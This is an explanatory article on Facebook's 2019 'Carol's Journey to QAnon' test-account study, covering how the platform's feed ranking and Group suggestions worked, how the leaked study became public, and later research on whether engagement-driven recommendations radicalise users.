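# "Carol's Journey to QAnon": Facebook's 2019 test account experiment

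## Facebook's recommendations in 2019 and how the study became public

In the summer of 2019, a Facebook researcher created an account for a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina named Carol Smith and recorded what the platform recommended to her. Within a week, the recommendations included QAnon, a conspiracy theory about Donald Trump and a secret ring of child abusers. People remember the study, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", because it showed that Facebook's own staff had seen its software recommend extremist material to an ordinary new user more than a year before the company banned QAnon.

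### QAnon on Facebook

QAnon began in October 2017, when someone signing as "Q" started posting on a fringe message board, claiming inside knowledge of the Trump administration. Followers came to believe, falsely, that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers that included leading Democrats. The movement had no formal membership, and much of its Facebook activity took place in Groups, the communities that users join and post in, and around Pages, the public profiles that users follow.

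Facebook had no general ban on QAnon in 2019 or for most of 2020, so a Group could promote the theory without breaking a rule. The steepest growth came after the Carol study, during the pandemic. In an internal report quoted in Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*, Facebook staff described QAnon content spreading through most of 2020 and counted more than 377,000 Group invitations from a single member in under five months. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked the study, told the House committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol that people could receive a Group's posts for 30 days after an invitation even if they didn't accept it, and that any engagement with those posts counted as a follow (*Continued Interview of Frances Haugen*, 2021).

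Early removals did little to discourage QAnon's followers. When Facebook took down five Pages, six Groups and 20 profiles in May 2020, some of the surviving Groups replaced "Q" in their names with "17", the letter's place in the alphabet, according to The Guardian's *Down the rabbit hole*. QAnon also spread that year on Instagram, which Facebook owns. Aniano (2023), in *We Are at War*, considers Instagram much less studied than Facebook as a place where people become radicalised.

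### How News Feed ranked posts

Carol's experience depended on two kinds of software. News Feed ranking ordered the posts users see when they open Facebook, while separate recommendation systems suggested Pages to follow and Groups to join. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, now publishes separate descriptions of its systems for Feed, Suggested Groups and Pages You May Like. A suggested Group may appear in the middle of the Feed, but according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the Feed's ranking software did not put it there.

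Three Facebook managers, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), describe how the company ranks posts in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* The software first gathers recent posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups, typically more than a thousand. It checks them for misinformation and other harms, and a simpler model then cuts the pool to about 500. More complex models predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it or engage in other ways, based on features of the post and the user's history, such as whose posts she has commented on and whether she prefers video to photographs. The system combines these predictions into one score for each post and sorts the posts by score. A last pass adds variety, so that the user does not get several videos in a row.

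The leaked documents give the weights for combining the predictions, which the article omits. In 2018 Facebook reorganised News Feed around a measure it called Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), which gave a post points for each kind of engagement. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* lists the original values: one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction such as "Love" or "Angry", five for a reshare, 15 for a comment, and 30 for a comment with a photo, video or link. In simplified form, Facebook scored a post for each user by multiplying the points for each action by the probability that the user would take it, then adding the results.

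Facebook told CBS News that the purpose was to favour posts that start conversations, particularly between family and friends. According to Just Security's *SEC Complaints Fallout from the Facebook Files Part 3*, Haugen's lawyers said instead that people had been posting less and the company wanted them to post more.

To illustrate what the weights could do, suppose 100 people see a photograph of a church picnic and another 100 see an angry post about the local school board.

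| Action | Points each | Picnic photo | School board post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 60 likes = 60 | 10 likes = 10 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 6 "Love" = 30 | 12 "Angry" = 60 |
| Reshare | 5 | 1 = 5 | 4 = 20 |
| Comment | 15 | 2 = 30 | 12 = 180 |
| Comment with photo, video or link | 30 | 0 | 2 = 60 |
| **Total** | | **125** | **330** |

The school board post scores more than two and a half times as high as the picnic post, even though six times as many people liked the picnic. Most of its points come from 14 comments, all of which might be objections. In a December 2019 report that CBS News reviewed, a Facebook researcher pointed out that users who comment to complain do not realise that the ranking software counts the complaint as engagement and will show them more posts of the same kind.

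Unlike the example, the real system used predictions for each user and had other rules that could lower a post's ranking. Facebook later cut the weight of the "Angry" reaction. The example also applies only to News Feed. No public document shows that MSI points decided which Groups Facebook suggested to Carol.

### How Facebook suggested Pages and Groups

The fullest technical account of the suggestions is *Recommending items to more than a billion people*, which Facebook's engineers wrote in June 2015, four years before the study. It describes collaborative filtering, a method that predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar tastes. Facebook used it for both "pages you might like" and "groups you should join".

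The method gives every user a list of numbers, and every Page or Group another list of the same length. To predict a user's interest in a Group, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products; a high total means a good match. The numbers start out random. Training repeatedly adjusts them until the totals match users' past behaviour as closely as possible, with a penalty that keeps the model from fitting that behaviour too exactly. In the engineers' first versions, a Page like or a Group join counted as a positive signal. Clear negative signals were scarce because few people leave Groups. The engineers therefore used randomly chosen Pages and Groups that the user had never followed or joined as negative examples, and gave these less weight. They also built a version that considered whether a user was actively viewing a Page or liking and commenting on posts in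 a Group.

The software can recommend a Group without any information about its subject. If many followers of the Fox News Page have also joined a certain Group, training moves that Group's numbers closer to theirs, and the system becomes likely to recommend the Group to the next person who follows Fox News. This works the same way whether the members discuss fishing or QAnon. The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) quotes Renée DiResta, a security researcher, who warned in 2018 that the Groups recommendation engine was "a conspiracy correlation index". Such a system would have little information about a new account with no friends, such as Carol's, except the first few Pages it followed.

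Meta's current description, *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*, dates from March 2025 and describes a similar basic process. The system collects Groups that a user's friends have joined or that relate to topics the user has recently engaged with. It removes those that break Facebook's rules or have very few members, then scores the rest. Its predictions include how likely the user is to join a Group, engage with it and comment in it, and one signal it uses is how similar the user is to existing members.

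Neither description covers 2019. The public documents do not show what goals Facebook had set for the Page and Group systems that year. Facebook may have designed them to maximize joins, activity after joining, or some mixture with weights unknown outside the company. Haugen's testimony is the best evidence. She told the House January 6 Select Committee that Facebook treated Groups with high engagement as higher in quality, and that it chose Groups in much the same way as it chose posts. Haugen had worked on election-related harms at Facebook and had read widely in its research, so her account deserves weight. But she was describing the system in general terms, as she understood it in December 2021.

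Although the systems had separate goals, they influenced one another. When a user followed a Page or joined a Group, its posts could then appear in her News Feed. Accepting one suggestion could therefore change what she read every day, and each like or comment on those posts gave Facebook new evidence of her tastes.

### From internal study to public record

Haugen left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of many internal documents. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them that September, and on 3 October she revealed her identity on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The next day, CBS News published her complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates American financial markets, in *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. The study of recommendations was included in a securities filing because her lawyers alleged, in at least eight complaints,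 that Facebook had misled its investors by making public statements that its own research contradicted.

The complaint about the 2020 election and the Capitol attack quoted a few sentences from the Carol study on how quickly the Page suggestions had turned to polarising and then conspiratorial material. Those sentences were the first part of the study that the public saw. The documents behind the complaints were still unpublished, and Just Security noted at the time that this made it hard to compare the company's figures on hate speech with those in its internal research.

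Haugen's lawyers had also given Congress the documents themselves, with names and some other details blacked out. A group of news organisations obtained these redacted copies. ABC News got its set from a congressional staff member, according to its article *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. The group began publishing on Friday 22 October 2021 under the shared name "The Facebook Papers". CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* puts the group at 17 American organisations. Hendrix (2021) counts 19 in *The Facebook Papers*, an index of the coverage, including one German and one French newspaper.

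Carol featured prominently in that first wave of coverage. Hendrix's index lists an NBC News article by Brandy Zadrozny on 22 October with "Carol's Journey" in its headline, a USA Today piece on 24 October about Carol and her liberal counterpart Karen, and a CNN report on 25 October about the "North Carolina mom". The Associated Press described the study at some length in *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021), which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried.

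John Pinette, Facebook's vice president of communications, objected that the papers were a "curated selection out of millions of documents" that could not support fair conclusions about the company. The objection has some merit. Haugen chose what to copy, and the New York Times acknowledged, in reporting that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted, that the documents do not give a complete picture of how Facebook made decisions. The objection is weaker for the Carol study, because Facebook has not disputed the study's existence or main findings. The company told CBS News that the study was a good example of the research it does to improve its systems.

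Two later projects aimed to let the public read the documents directly. The technology site Gizmodo worked with a committee of academics and a civil liberties specialist to redact the documents and release them in batches between April 2022 and June 2023. Its directory, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues' *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, does not list the Carol study. According to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About Donald Trump*, two files called "Facebook Insurrection", which might have included the study, contain user reports and emergency measures from around the Capitol attack.

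The other collection is FBarchive, at Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab, which received leaked material from an anonymous sender in November 2021. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Introducing FBarchive*, the archive has been open since October 2023 to anyone who registers for a free account and holds more than 800 documents. Gizmodo puts the full leak at more than 1,300, so the archive may well be incomplete. Whether it includes the Carol study is unconfirmed.

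The transcript of Haugen's interview with the House January 6 Select Committee on 17 December 2021 is the closest thing to an official record of the study. The committee's investigators entered the study as exhibit F, Haugen confirmed that she had supplied it, and both sides referred to particular pages. Public knowledge of the experiment comes from that transcript, the quotations in the SEC complaint and journalists who read the redacted copy.

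Second-hand accounts of the study can mislead in small ways. After describing its findings, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes "the researcher" as saying that Facebook had known "for over a year" where its recommendations led. Vice, drawing on the complaint, attributes the same words to a farewell note that an employee wrote in late 2020. The remark mentions QAnon's congressional candidates and its rise to national prominence, so it dates from the time of that note and cannot be a finding of the 2019 experiment.

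## What the researcher did and what Facebook recommended

The researcher who created Carol Smith studied polarisation at Facebook. In July 2019 she described the experiment in an internal report, "Carol's Journey to QAnon: A Test User Study of Misinfo & Polarization Risks Encountered through ...". A test user is an account that a researcher runs for an invented person to see what the platform shows that person. Since the account has no friends and no history, everything that appears on it results from the researcher's choices and Facebook's software.

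### Setting up the account

The researcher made Carol 41 years old and gave her the views of a typical "strong conservative" who was not an extremist, according to the Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Published accounts of what Carol first followed overlap but differ in some details. Mac and Frenkel (2021), in *Internal alarm, public shrugs*, name Fox News and Sinclair Broadcasting, which owns local television stations across the United States. Vice, drawing on Haugen's SEC complaint, names Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump, and describes the Pages as high-quality or verified. The Associated Press adds an interest in Christianity and humour Groups that mocked liberals. It is unclear whether Carol started with the humour Groups or joined them after an early suggestion. If she started with them, the first polarising suggestions are a little less surprising than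 if she had followed only a news channel.

Vice also refers to several new accounts. This is probably a mistake, because Facebook spokesman Andy Stone called the work "a study of one hypothetical user" and the other news reports describe a single account.

After the first follows, the account engaged only with content Facebook recommended, according to CBS News. Haugen described a similar method to the House January 6th Select Committee, in which an account with no friends clicks on whatever Facebook offers, follows the Pages and joins the Groups. But the Associated Press reports that Carol did not accept every suggestion. She turned down a QAnon-linked Group because the researcher had imagined her as someone with no natural interest in conspiracy theories.

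The better reading is that Carol acted only on recommendations but not on all of them, which is consistent with these accounts. The Associated Press describes a particular refusal and the reason for it, while Haugen was summarising a whole series of tests. The published quotations don't include the researcher's own statement of the rule she followed, so it is hard to say how often she refused a recommendation on Carol's behalf.

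### From Fox News to QAnon

The suggested Pages changed first. Within one day they "had already devolved toward polarizing content", the researcher wrote in the complaint, as quoted by Vice. The Associated Press quotes her describing a "quite troubling, polarizing state" at the same point. Neither outlet names the Pages, so readers have only her judgement of them. Within two days, the suggestions included conspiracy content.

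Accounts differ on when QAnon first appeared. The complaint quotes the researcher as writing that it took "less than 1 week" to get a QAnon recommendation. According to the Associated Press, the QAnon-linked Group that Carol declined appeared on day 2. Ryan Mac, one of the two New York Times reporters, said in WNYC Studios' *The Role Facebook Played in the Attack on the U.S. Capitol* that QAnon content arrived within three days.

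A passage on page 15 of the study explains most of the disagreement. According to the passage, which the committee's investigator cited to Haugen, Facebook made an explicit QAnon recommendation less than a week after the account opened, and had recommended "implicit QAnon content" before that. The Group recommended on day 2 was probably implicit content, perhaps using the movement's themes without its name. The study therefore supports "less than a week" for an explicit QAnon recommendation. The claim that Carol was offered QAnon on her second day is defensible only if "QAnon" includes anything connected with the movement.

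Group suggestions also narrowed quickly. Looking through the study during the interview, Haugen said "Groups You Should Join" had very quickly filled up entirely with political and right-leaning material. She explained this with a distinction engineers use for all recommendation systems. A system "exploits" when it offers more of what it already knows a person likes, and "explores" when it tries something different to see if she likes that too. A system that explored more might have offered Carol a gardening Group or a local parents' Group. Haugen thought Facebook's exploited too much. That is a reasonable inference from the narrowing, although she was interpreting the results and not describing the system's settings.

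Carol could ignore the suggestions Facebook made in the first few days, but after about a week her News Feed itself contained "a barrage of extreme, conspiratorial and graphic content", as the Associated Press quotes the study. This happened even though she had declined to join the QAnon-linked Group. Some posts revived the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Others linked Bill and Hillary Clinton to the murder of a former Arkansas state senator.

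Within three weeks, the feed had become "a constant flow of misleading, polarizing and low-quality content", according to a description that Mac and Frenkel quote. Mac told WNYC that Facebook kept suggesting QAnon Pages and Groups during this time. CNN reporter Donie O'Sullivan said it also recommended material from the Three Percenters, an American militia movement. Hall describes O'Sullivan's broadcast in *CNN's Donie O'Sullivan Maps How Liking Fox News and Trump on Facebook*.

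CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* goes further than the researcher did, reporting that after a few days the account saw only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content. The researcher's wording was strong but included "low-quality", a term that covers much material that is neither false nor violent. No published excerpt gives the share of Carol's feed in each category.

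### Who ran the Pages and Groups

The Associated Press reports that much of the worst content came from Groups that were run from abroad or whose administrators had a record of breaking Facebook's rules on bot activity. Haugen read part of the relevant passage to the committee. Several of the Pages and Groups had shared "problematic content" and showed other signs of low quality. Facebook staff had often deleted things their administrators had posted or run, and some of the Pages and Groups had administrators in common.

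Haugen said some of these administrators had already lost other Groups for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", Facebook's term for accounts that work together while misleading people about who is behind them. She also described a loophole that may explain how such people kept running Groups. As she understood it, until fairly close to the 2020 election, the administrators of a Group that Facebook had removed for violence could open another with the same name. Facebook would treat it as new and remove it only after it had built up its own record of violations.

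Haugen drew two conclusions from the passage. The first was that overlapping administrators are a sign of a coordinated movement. This is plausible for QAnon, whose supporters did run clusters of Groups, but Pages run by one person to make money would also have overlapping administrators. The second was that Facebook knew it was pushing people into Groups with known problems. The company did have records of past violations, since the researcher could look them up, but it is not publicly known whether the recommendation software used those records in 2019, or how heavily it weighted them.

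### The account in India

Haugen told the committee that the data scientist who ran the Carol study carried out three such studies, the first in India, Facebook's largest market. The invented user in the Indian study was a 21-year-old woman. According to The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*, the researcher opened the account on 4 February 2019 to see Facebook as a person living in Kerala would. For three weeks the account followed every recommendation to join Groups, watch videos and explore Pages. This rule was stricter than the one for Carol's account, which allowed the researcher to refuse recommendations that didn't fit the character.

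Haugen remembered the set-up differently. She said the account had expressed interest in topics connected with the BJP, India's governing Hindu nationalist party. If she is right, a feed full of nationalist posts is much less remarkable. But The New York Times and the Associated Press both describe an account that only followed recommendations. Their version is more likely to be correct because they were reporting on the document itself.

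During the three weeks, a militant attack in disputed Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers and brought India close to war with Pakistan. The researcher wrote that the feed became a "near constant barrage of polarizing nationalist content, misinformation, and violence and gore", according to Michigan Public's *Facebook dithered in curbing divisive user content in India* (2021), an Associated Press story. One picture showed a man holding another man's severed head, with a Pakistani flag over the victim and an Indian flag in place of his head. A feature labelled "Popular Across Facebook" displayed unverified posts about India's retaliatory air strikes, including an image of a napalm bomb from a video game.

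Some of this material came through Groups that had nothing to do with politics. A Group called "Laughing and things that make you laugh" shared a Hindi post announcing as "Hot News" that a bomb had killed 300 terrorists in Pakistan, according to BusinessWorld's *In just 21 days, Facebook led new user to gore, fake news*. The researcher had joined the Group on Facebook's recommendation and was surprised to find false war news there, The Federal reports. She called the whole experience an "integrity nightmare" and wrote that she had seen more pictures of dead people in those three weeks than in the rest of her life.

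In her report, "An Indian Test User's Descent into a Sea of Polarizing, Nationalistic Messages", she acknowledged that the three weeks were not typical. She claimed that unmoderated content "could totally take over" during a major crisis, and pointed to "blind spots" in Facebook's handling of local languages. She ended by asking whether the company had an extra responsibility to prevent harm from content it had recommended. Facebook later told the Associated Press that the test had led to "deeper, more rigorous analysis" of its recommendation systems and to changes in its products.

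### The liberal account

For the other American test, the researcher invented a liberal user, Karen Jones. Mac and Frenkel say this test came after Carol's, though Haugen was unsure of the order. The researcher followed left-leaning news sources and again engaged only with what Facebook recommended.

Within days the account was receiving "Moscow Mitch" memes, CBS News reports. Critics had given the Republican senator Mitch McConnell that nickname after he blocked bills to protect American elections from foreign interference. Facebook also recommended Pages that spread misinformation. Mac told WNYC that these passed off old news stories as new and shared inaccurate memes about Donald Trump. He had seen nothing in the report to suggest that Facebook had pushed Karen towards a conspiracy theory.

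Much less is public about Karen than about Carol. There is no day-by-day account of the suggestions, no full list of first follows and no description of who ran the Pages. The claim that Karen's case involved no conspiracy theory therefore rests mainly on Mac's reading of the report.

| | Indian user | Carol Smith | Karen Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | No chosen interests reported | Conservative news and politicians | Left-leaning news |
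| **Response to suggestions** | Followed all of them | Followed some, declined a QAnon-linked Group | Engaged only with recommended content |
| **Reported period** | Three weeks | Three weeks | First few days |
| **What appeared** | Nationalism, anti-Muslim posts, false war news, gore | Conspiracy theories, QAnon, militia content | Partisan memes, misleading news |

The American accounts, Carol and Karen, told Facebook something about their politics before the suggestions began, so those tests show how the software built on a stated preference. The Indian user apparently stated none, which makes her feed better evidence of what Facebook showed new users by default, at least in a country on the edge of war.

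The two American accounts are easier to compare, because the researcher, the method and the country were the same. Facebook's recommendations to both moved from mainstream sources to misleading ones, but only Carol is known to have been recommended a conspiracy theory. One possible reason is that Facebook recommended what similar users had chosen, a method called collaborative filtering. Carol would then have been shown what other Fox News and Trump followers chose, and Karen what a different group chose. The published parts of the two studies do not test this explanation.

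In all three cases the researcher reached poor or harmful material without searching for it, and for both American accounts the change began within days. According to Haugen, another Facebook team, Strategic Response, later used the same method to check rumours that people interested in healthy eating were being shown content related to anorexia, and got a similar result.

### Proposals and reactions

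At the end of the Carol study, the researcher recommended a range of safety measures, and the Associated Press lists three of them. Facebook could remove content with known conspiracy references. It could stop giving "top contributor" badges to people who posted misinformation in comments, since a badge makes a commenter look like a trusted member of the community. It could also verify Page administrators' identities at a lower follower count. Facebook already did this for larger Pages, so a lower threshold would have covered more of the small operators who had appeared in Carol's recommendations.

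The last proposal follows most directly from her findings about foreign operators and repeat offenders. The first would have been the most far-reaching, since Facebook still allowed QAnon content. None of the three would have changed how the software chose Pages and Groups for a new user, though it might have had fewer bad ones to choose from. The full list may have included measures that would have changed this.

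The Associated Press reports that almost all the colleagues who read the study were supportive. One praised it as thorough, well-outlined and "disturbing", then asked the researcher, "Do you know of any concrete changes that came out of this?" No reply from her has been published.

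## What the experiment shows about engagement-driven recommendations

People often cite the Carol study as proof that software built to maximise engagement draws ordinary users towards extremism. The argument has four steps:

1. Carol's account showed no interest in conspiracy theories.
2. Facebook's own systems supplied the path to them.
3. Those systems favour whatever people are likely to act on.
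4. The pursuit of engagement therefore leads ordinary users to extreme content.

The study is good evidence that Facebook's recommendations led the test account to QAnon content. It is much weaker evidence about why Facebook recommended that content, and it cannot show how often real people were led to it in the same way or what they came to believe.

### What Carol's choices told Facebook

Carol acted only on what Facebook recommended, and the researcher turned down a QAnon-linked Group, so the account had shown no interest in conspiracy theories. But its activity had given Facebook a good deal of information about her politics. For *You See It, They Don't* (2026), researchers opened four Instagram accounts, two Democratic and two Republican, and used each only to follow politicians from one party. That was enough to fill each account's feed mostly with posts from its own side. Watching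 is a weaker signal, at least on TikTok. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), viewing partisan videos did not on its own produce meaningful political personalisation for the 25 accounts.

The test account began by following the Pages of Fox News and Donald Trump, which was not a neutral starting point, especially if many of their followers had joined QAnon Groups by 2019. That makes the result less surprising, but it is just as troubling because millions of Americans followed the same Pages.

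Carol was less typical in how she behaved afterwards. A real user's feed would also have included photos from relatives and posts from old school friends, and most people ignore most suggestions. Suppose that reaching a QAnon Group took four accepted suggestions, and that a typical user accepted one suggestion in ten. Only one user in 10,000 would reach the Group that way, but that would still be 10,000 people out of 100 million users. A test account that accepts most suggestions can show that such a path exists, but it can't measure how many people take it.

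The researcher's judgement also affects what a test account is shown. *Portraits of Mis-/Disinformation Through the Research Persona Method* (Akhavi and Sharp, 2026) describes a team that met weekly for three months to decide what an invented woman, Carolina, would do on TikTok. The team had made her anxious about the climate and keen on aircraft. After she liked an aviation video, TikTok showed her more and more about space and UFOs. If the team had given her a different hobby, it would probably have seen something else. The Facebook researcher made similar decisions whenever she accepted or refused a suggestion for Carol.

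The claim that Facebook led Carol to QAnon still holds, since she had no friends who could have done so. Facebook also recommended QAnon to accounts outside the company. The Guardian's 2020 investigation, which the Taipei Times reprinted, began when Facebook suggested a QAnon Group to a reporter's account that had joined anti-vaccine, anti-lockdown and pro-Trump Groups. Erin Gallagher, who studies extremism on social media, got a similar suggestion soon after joining an anti-lockdown Group. Brian Friedberg, a Harvard researcher, received so many after liking QAnon Pages that he worried Facebook would mistake him for a bot. Carol's test is more striking because it began with a national news channel, while these three accounts all started closer to QAnon.

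### How many people joined through suggestions

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Facebook's own researchers had found in 2016 that 64% of joins to extremist Groups came from the company's recommendation tools, mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". This figure matters because it measures joins by real people, whereas Carol's test recorded what Facebook recommended to an invented user. However, the Journal described the research as a study of large political Groups in Germany, so the American share may have been different. Facebook has not published the definition of "extremist" used in the research.

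A count of joins also doesn't establish what caused them. Someone who joins through a suggestion might otherwise have searched for the Group or accepted a friend's invitation. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), Sharma, Hofman and Watts give the example of a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. If she would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommendation did not cause her visit to the page. They estimated that at least three-quarters of the clicks on Amazon's recommendations would have happened without them. The proportion may well be lower for extremist Groups, since people cannot search for a movement they have never heard of.

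Facebook's leaked paper *Identifying pathways to harmful groups about nudity* (2021) shows how much the two ways of measuring can differ. It came from a project called Drebbel, which Cameron and colleagues list as a system for measuring possible rabbit holes. The researchers looked for "gateway groups", where joining one sharply raised the predicted chance that a user would later join a harmful Group. Among gateway group members, "Groups You Should Join" was the largest source of joins to harmful Groups, with more than 1.2 million confirmed.

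A comparison between users suggested a smaller effect. Among people who had joined one of the top 100 gateway Groups, 10.77% of those exposed to the suggestions later joined a Group that Facebook classed as unsuitable for recommendation, compared with 8.78% of those who were not exposed. If the two sets of users were otherwise alike, most of the joins would have happened anyway. They may not have been alike, and people may seek out nudity more readily than an obscure conspiracy theory. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat 64% as the share of joins that would disappear if Facebook stopped making suggestions.

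The Guardian's figures suggest a larger effect for QAnon. Over about a month in 2020, the QAnon Groups and Pages it was tracking grew by about 8.5% overall, while those Facebook had recommended grew by 19.9%. Popular Groups might grow faster and also get more recommendations, which would explain some of the gap. But one recommended Page, "We are 'Q'", grew from about 24,000 followers to 38,000 even though it had posted nothing since February. An inactive Page gives people little to share, so recommendations probably brought in many of the new followers.

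### Engagement and what users want

Facebook's staff had evidence that engagement was a poor guide to what users wanted. CBS News reports that internal research found that engaging with a post "doesn't necessarily mean that a user actually wants to see more of something". According to a December 2019 report, users had told Facebook what they wanted to see more of, and the company had ignored them for "business reasons". In November 2019, a researcher wrote that reshares and "Angry" and "Haha" reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality political news.

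These findings support the claim that rewarding engagement favoured bad content in News Feed, where the MSI points applied. They are less informative about Page and Group suggestions, because what those were optimised for in 2019 is not public.

Carol's engagement was an extreme case of a misleading signal, since it reflected no one's wishes. The researcher accepted suggestions because her method required it, and Facebook's software could not distinguish this from enthusiasm. Real users can send similarly misleading signals when they join a Group out of curiosity or to argue with its members.

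AI safety writers use recommendation systems as a familiar example of optimizing a measurable target that diverges from what people want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that software rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users' views more extreme, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. In *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues found that companies had adjusted their systems to serve values such as well-being and accuracy, but had tackled problems one at a time and rarely involved users. They proposed using methods from AI alignment research to learn more directly what people value.

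Both works appeared before the leak, so neither could draw on the Carol study. The study would have supported only part of Russell's argument. A test account like Carol can show that clicks are a poor measure of what a user wants, but it has no opinions of its own, so it can't show whether the software changes them.

### Member overlap as a rival explanation

An overlap between QAnon's members and Fox News's followers could have led Facebook to suggest QAnon to Carol even if its software had ignored every comment and reaction. Renée DiResta's phrase "a conspiracy correlation index" points to this explanation, so engagement may not be the main reason for the suggestion.

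Both explanations can be true, since overlap is one way to predict whether someone will join a Group and take part in it. But the remedies differ. Cutting the points for comments would do little about suggestions that came from overlap. To change those, Facebook would have to exclude certain Groups or add variety.

An invented example shows why Carol's results cannot settle the matter. Suppose Facebook could suggest any of three Groups to her:

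| Group | Members who also follow Fox News | Weekly comments per member |
|---|---|---|
| County gardening | 15% | 0.3 |
| Church fellowship | 40% | 1 |
| QAnon | 70% | 6 |

Ranking Groups by overlap and ranking them by activity both put the QAnon Group first, so the researcher could not tell from the suggestion which ranking produced it. She would have needed to compare Carol with a second account that had the same first follows and the same rule for accepting suggestions, but was shown Groups ranked by overlap alone. The liberal test account, Karen Jones, does not provide this comparison because the researcher changed the user and kept the ranking the same.

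Research on Facebook's news audience makes the overlap explanation plausible. According to AllSides' *Facebook opened its doors to researchers* (2023), data on 208 million American users showed that conservatives were more cut off from other audiences than liberals and encountered far more misinformation. If so, fewer steps separated mainstream Pages from false ones for a conservative user, which could also explain why Carol fared worse than Karen. But years of engagement-based ranking may have helped create those audiences, so the finding doesn't rule out engagement as a cause.

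### Tests that included a comparison

Researchers have since run the kind of comparison that the Carol study lacked, though mostly on other platforms. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a 2024 Twitter audit by Duskin and colleagues, in which test accounts built their networks with or without the site's "Who to Follow" suggestions. Accounts that relied on the suggestions ended up in densely connected networks. But these networks were less politically uniform than those built through other users' endorsements, and gave the accounts fewer chances to encounter false stories about the election.

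In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated the effect of YouTube's recommendations from the effect of users' own choices. They created more than 150 Google accounts and had each bot watch videos from a real person's history so that YouTube would learn that person's tastes. One bot then continued with the person's actual viewing history, while "counterfactual" bots followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the counterfactual bots watched less partisan material than the real users had, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan content.

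The result seriously challenges the general claim that recommendations radicalise people, but it applies only to YouTube after the company changed its system in 2019, and platforms can differ greatly. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), a test account that followed American political accounts and liked selected posts got about 41% political content in Instagram's Explore feed. A TikTok account run similarly but following German politics got under 10%.

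The closest comparison on Facebook is a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues. For three months around the 2020 election, they showed randomly selected, consenting users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Users also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate contacts, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. Their political knowledge and attitudes did not measurably change.

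Untrustworthy content increased when Facebook turned off engagement-based ranking, which is awkward for critics of that ranking. But the ranking also pushed down posts that Facebook had flagged as harmful, and a newest-first feed cannot do this, so the experiment removed a safeguard as well as ranking for engagement. It also changed only the order of the feed, so it cannot show what a different way of suggesting Groups would have done for someone like Carol.

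### From seeing to believing

Carol's test is evidence about seeing a QAnon Group, but not about joining one or coming to believe in QAnon. Support for the movement remained low while it was spreading on Facebook. In *Who Supports QAnon?*, Enders, Uscinski and colleagues analysed six opinion polls from 2018 to 2020 and called that support "meager".

For exposure among real users, the most extensive evidence comes from Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. They examined 231 million adult American Facebook accounts in the period around the 2020 election and measured how much content came from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. For the median user, it was 1.1% of what they saw. But exposure was very uneven:

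- About 53 million accounts, or 23% of users, received nearly 80% of the content from these sources.
- For the most exposed 2.5%, such sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from Pages and Groups.

That last group would be nearly six million accounts. Carol's feed resembled theirs far more than the median user's, so the experiment is best understood as a picture of an unusual but large minority. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the study's authors, suggests in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who encounter such content already hold strong views and may deliberately seek it out. That is probably true of many of them, but Carol's case shows that seeking it out isn't necessary.

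The same study included an experiment on nearly 16,000 consenting users. For three months, the researchers removed posts by the untrustworthy sources from half of the users' feeds, which cut exposure by about 70%. Belief in false claims, polarisation and the other outcomes did not measurably change, even among the heaviest consumers, although the estimates for this group were less precise. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of their 23,377 participants and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined two large surveys with records of people's online activity and found that using Facebook was not associated with a significant decline in their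 ability to tell true claims from false ones.

These results make it unlikely that a few months of bad recommendations change most users' beliefs, but they are less reassuring about people in Carol's position. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, points out that the 2026 experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Facebook was also running 63 emergency election measures that had already reduced falsehoods for everyone. A source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had flagged it twice, so a QAnon Group they never examined would have counted as trustworthy.

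Meta's role is another reason for caution. The company supplied the data and the measuring tools, and 12 of the 30 authors were current or former employees. Its academic partners took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks* (2026), they had agreed at the outset that Meta could not interfere with publication. Even so, the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission", and outsiders cannot repeat the work without the company's cooperation.

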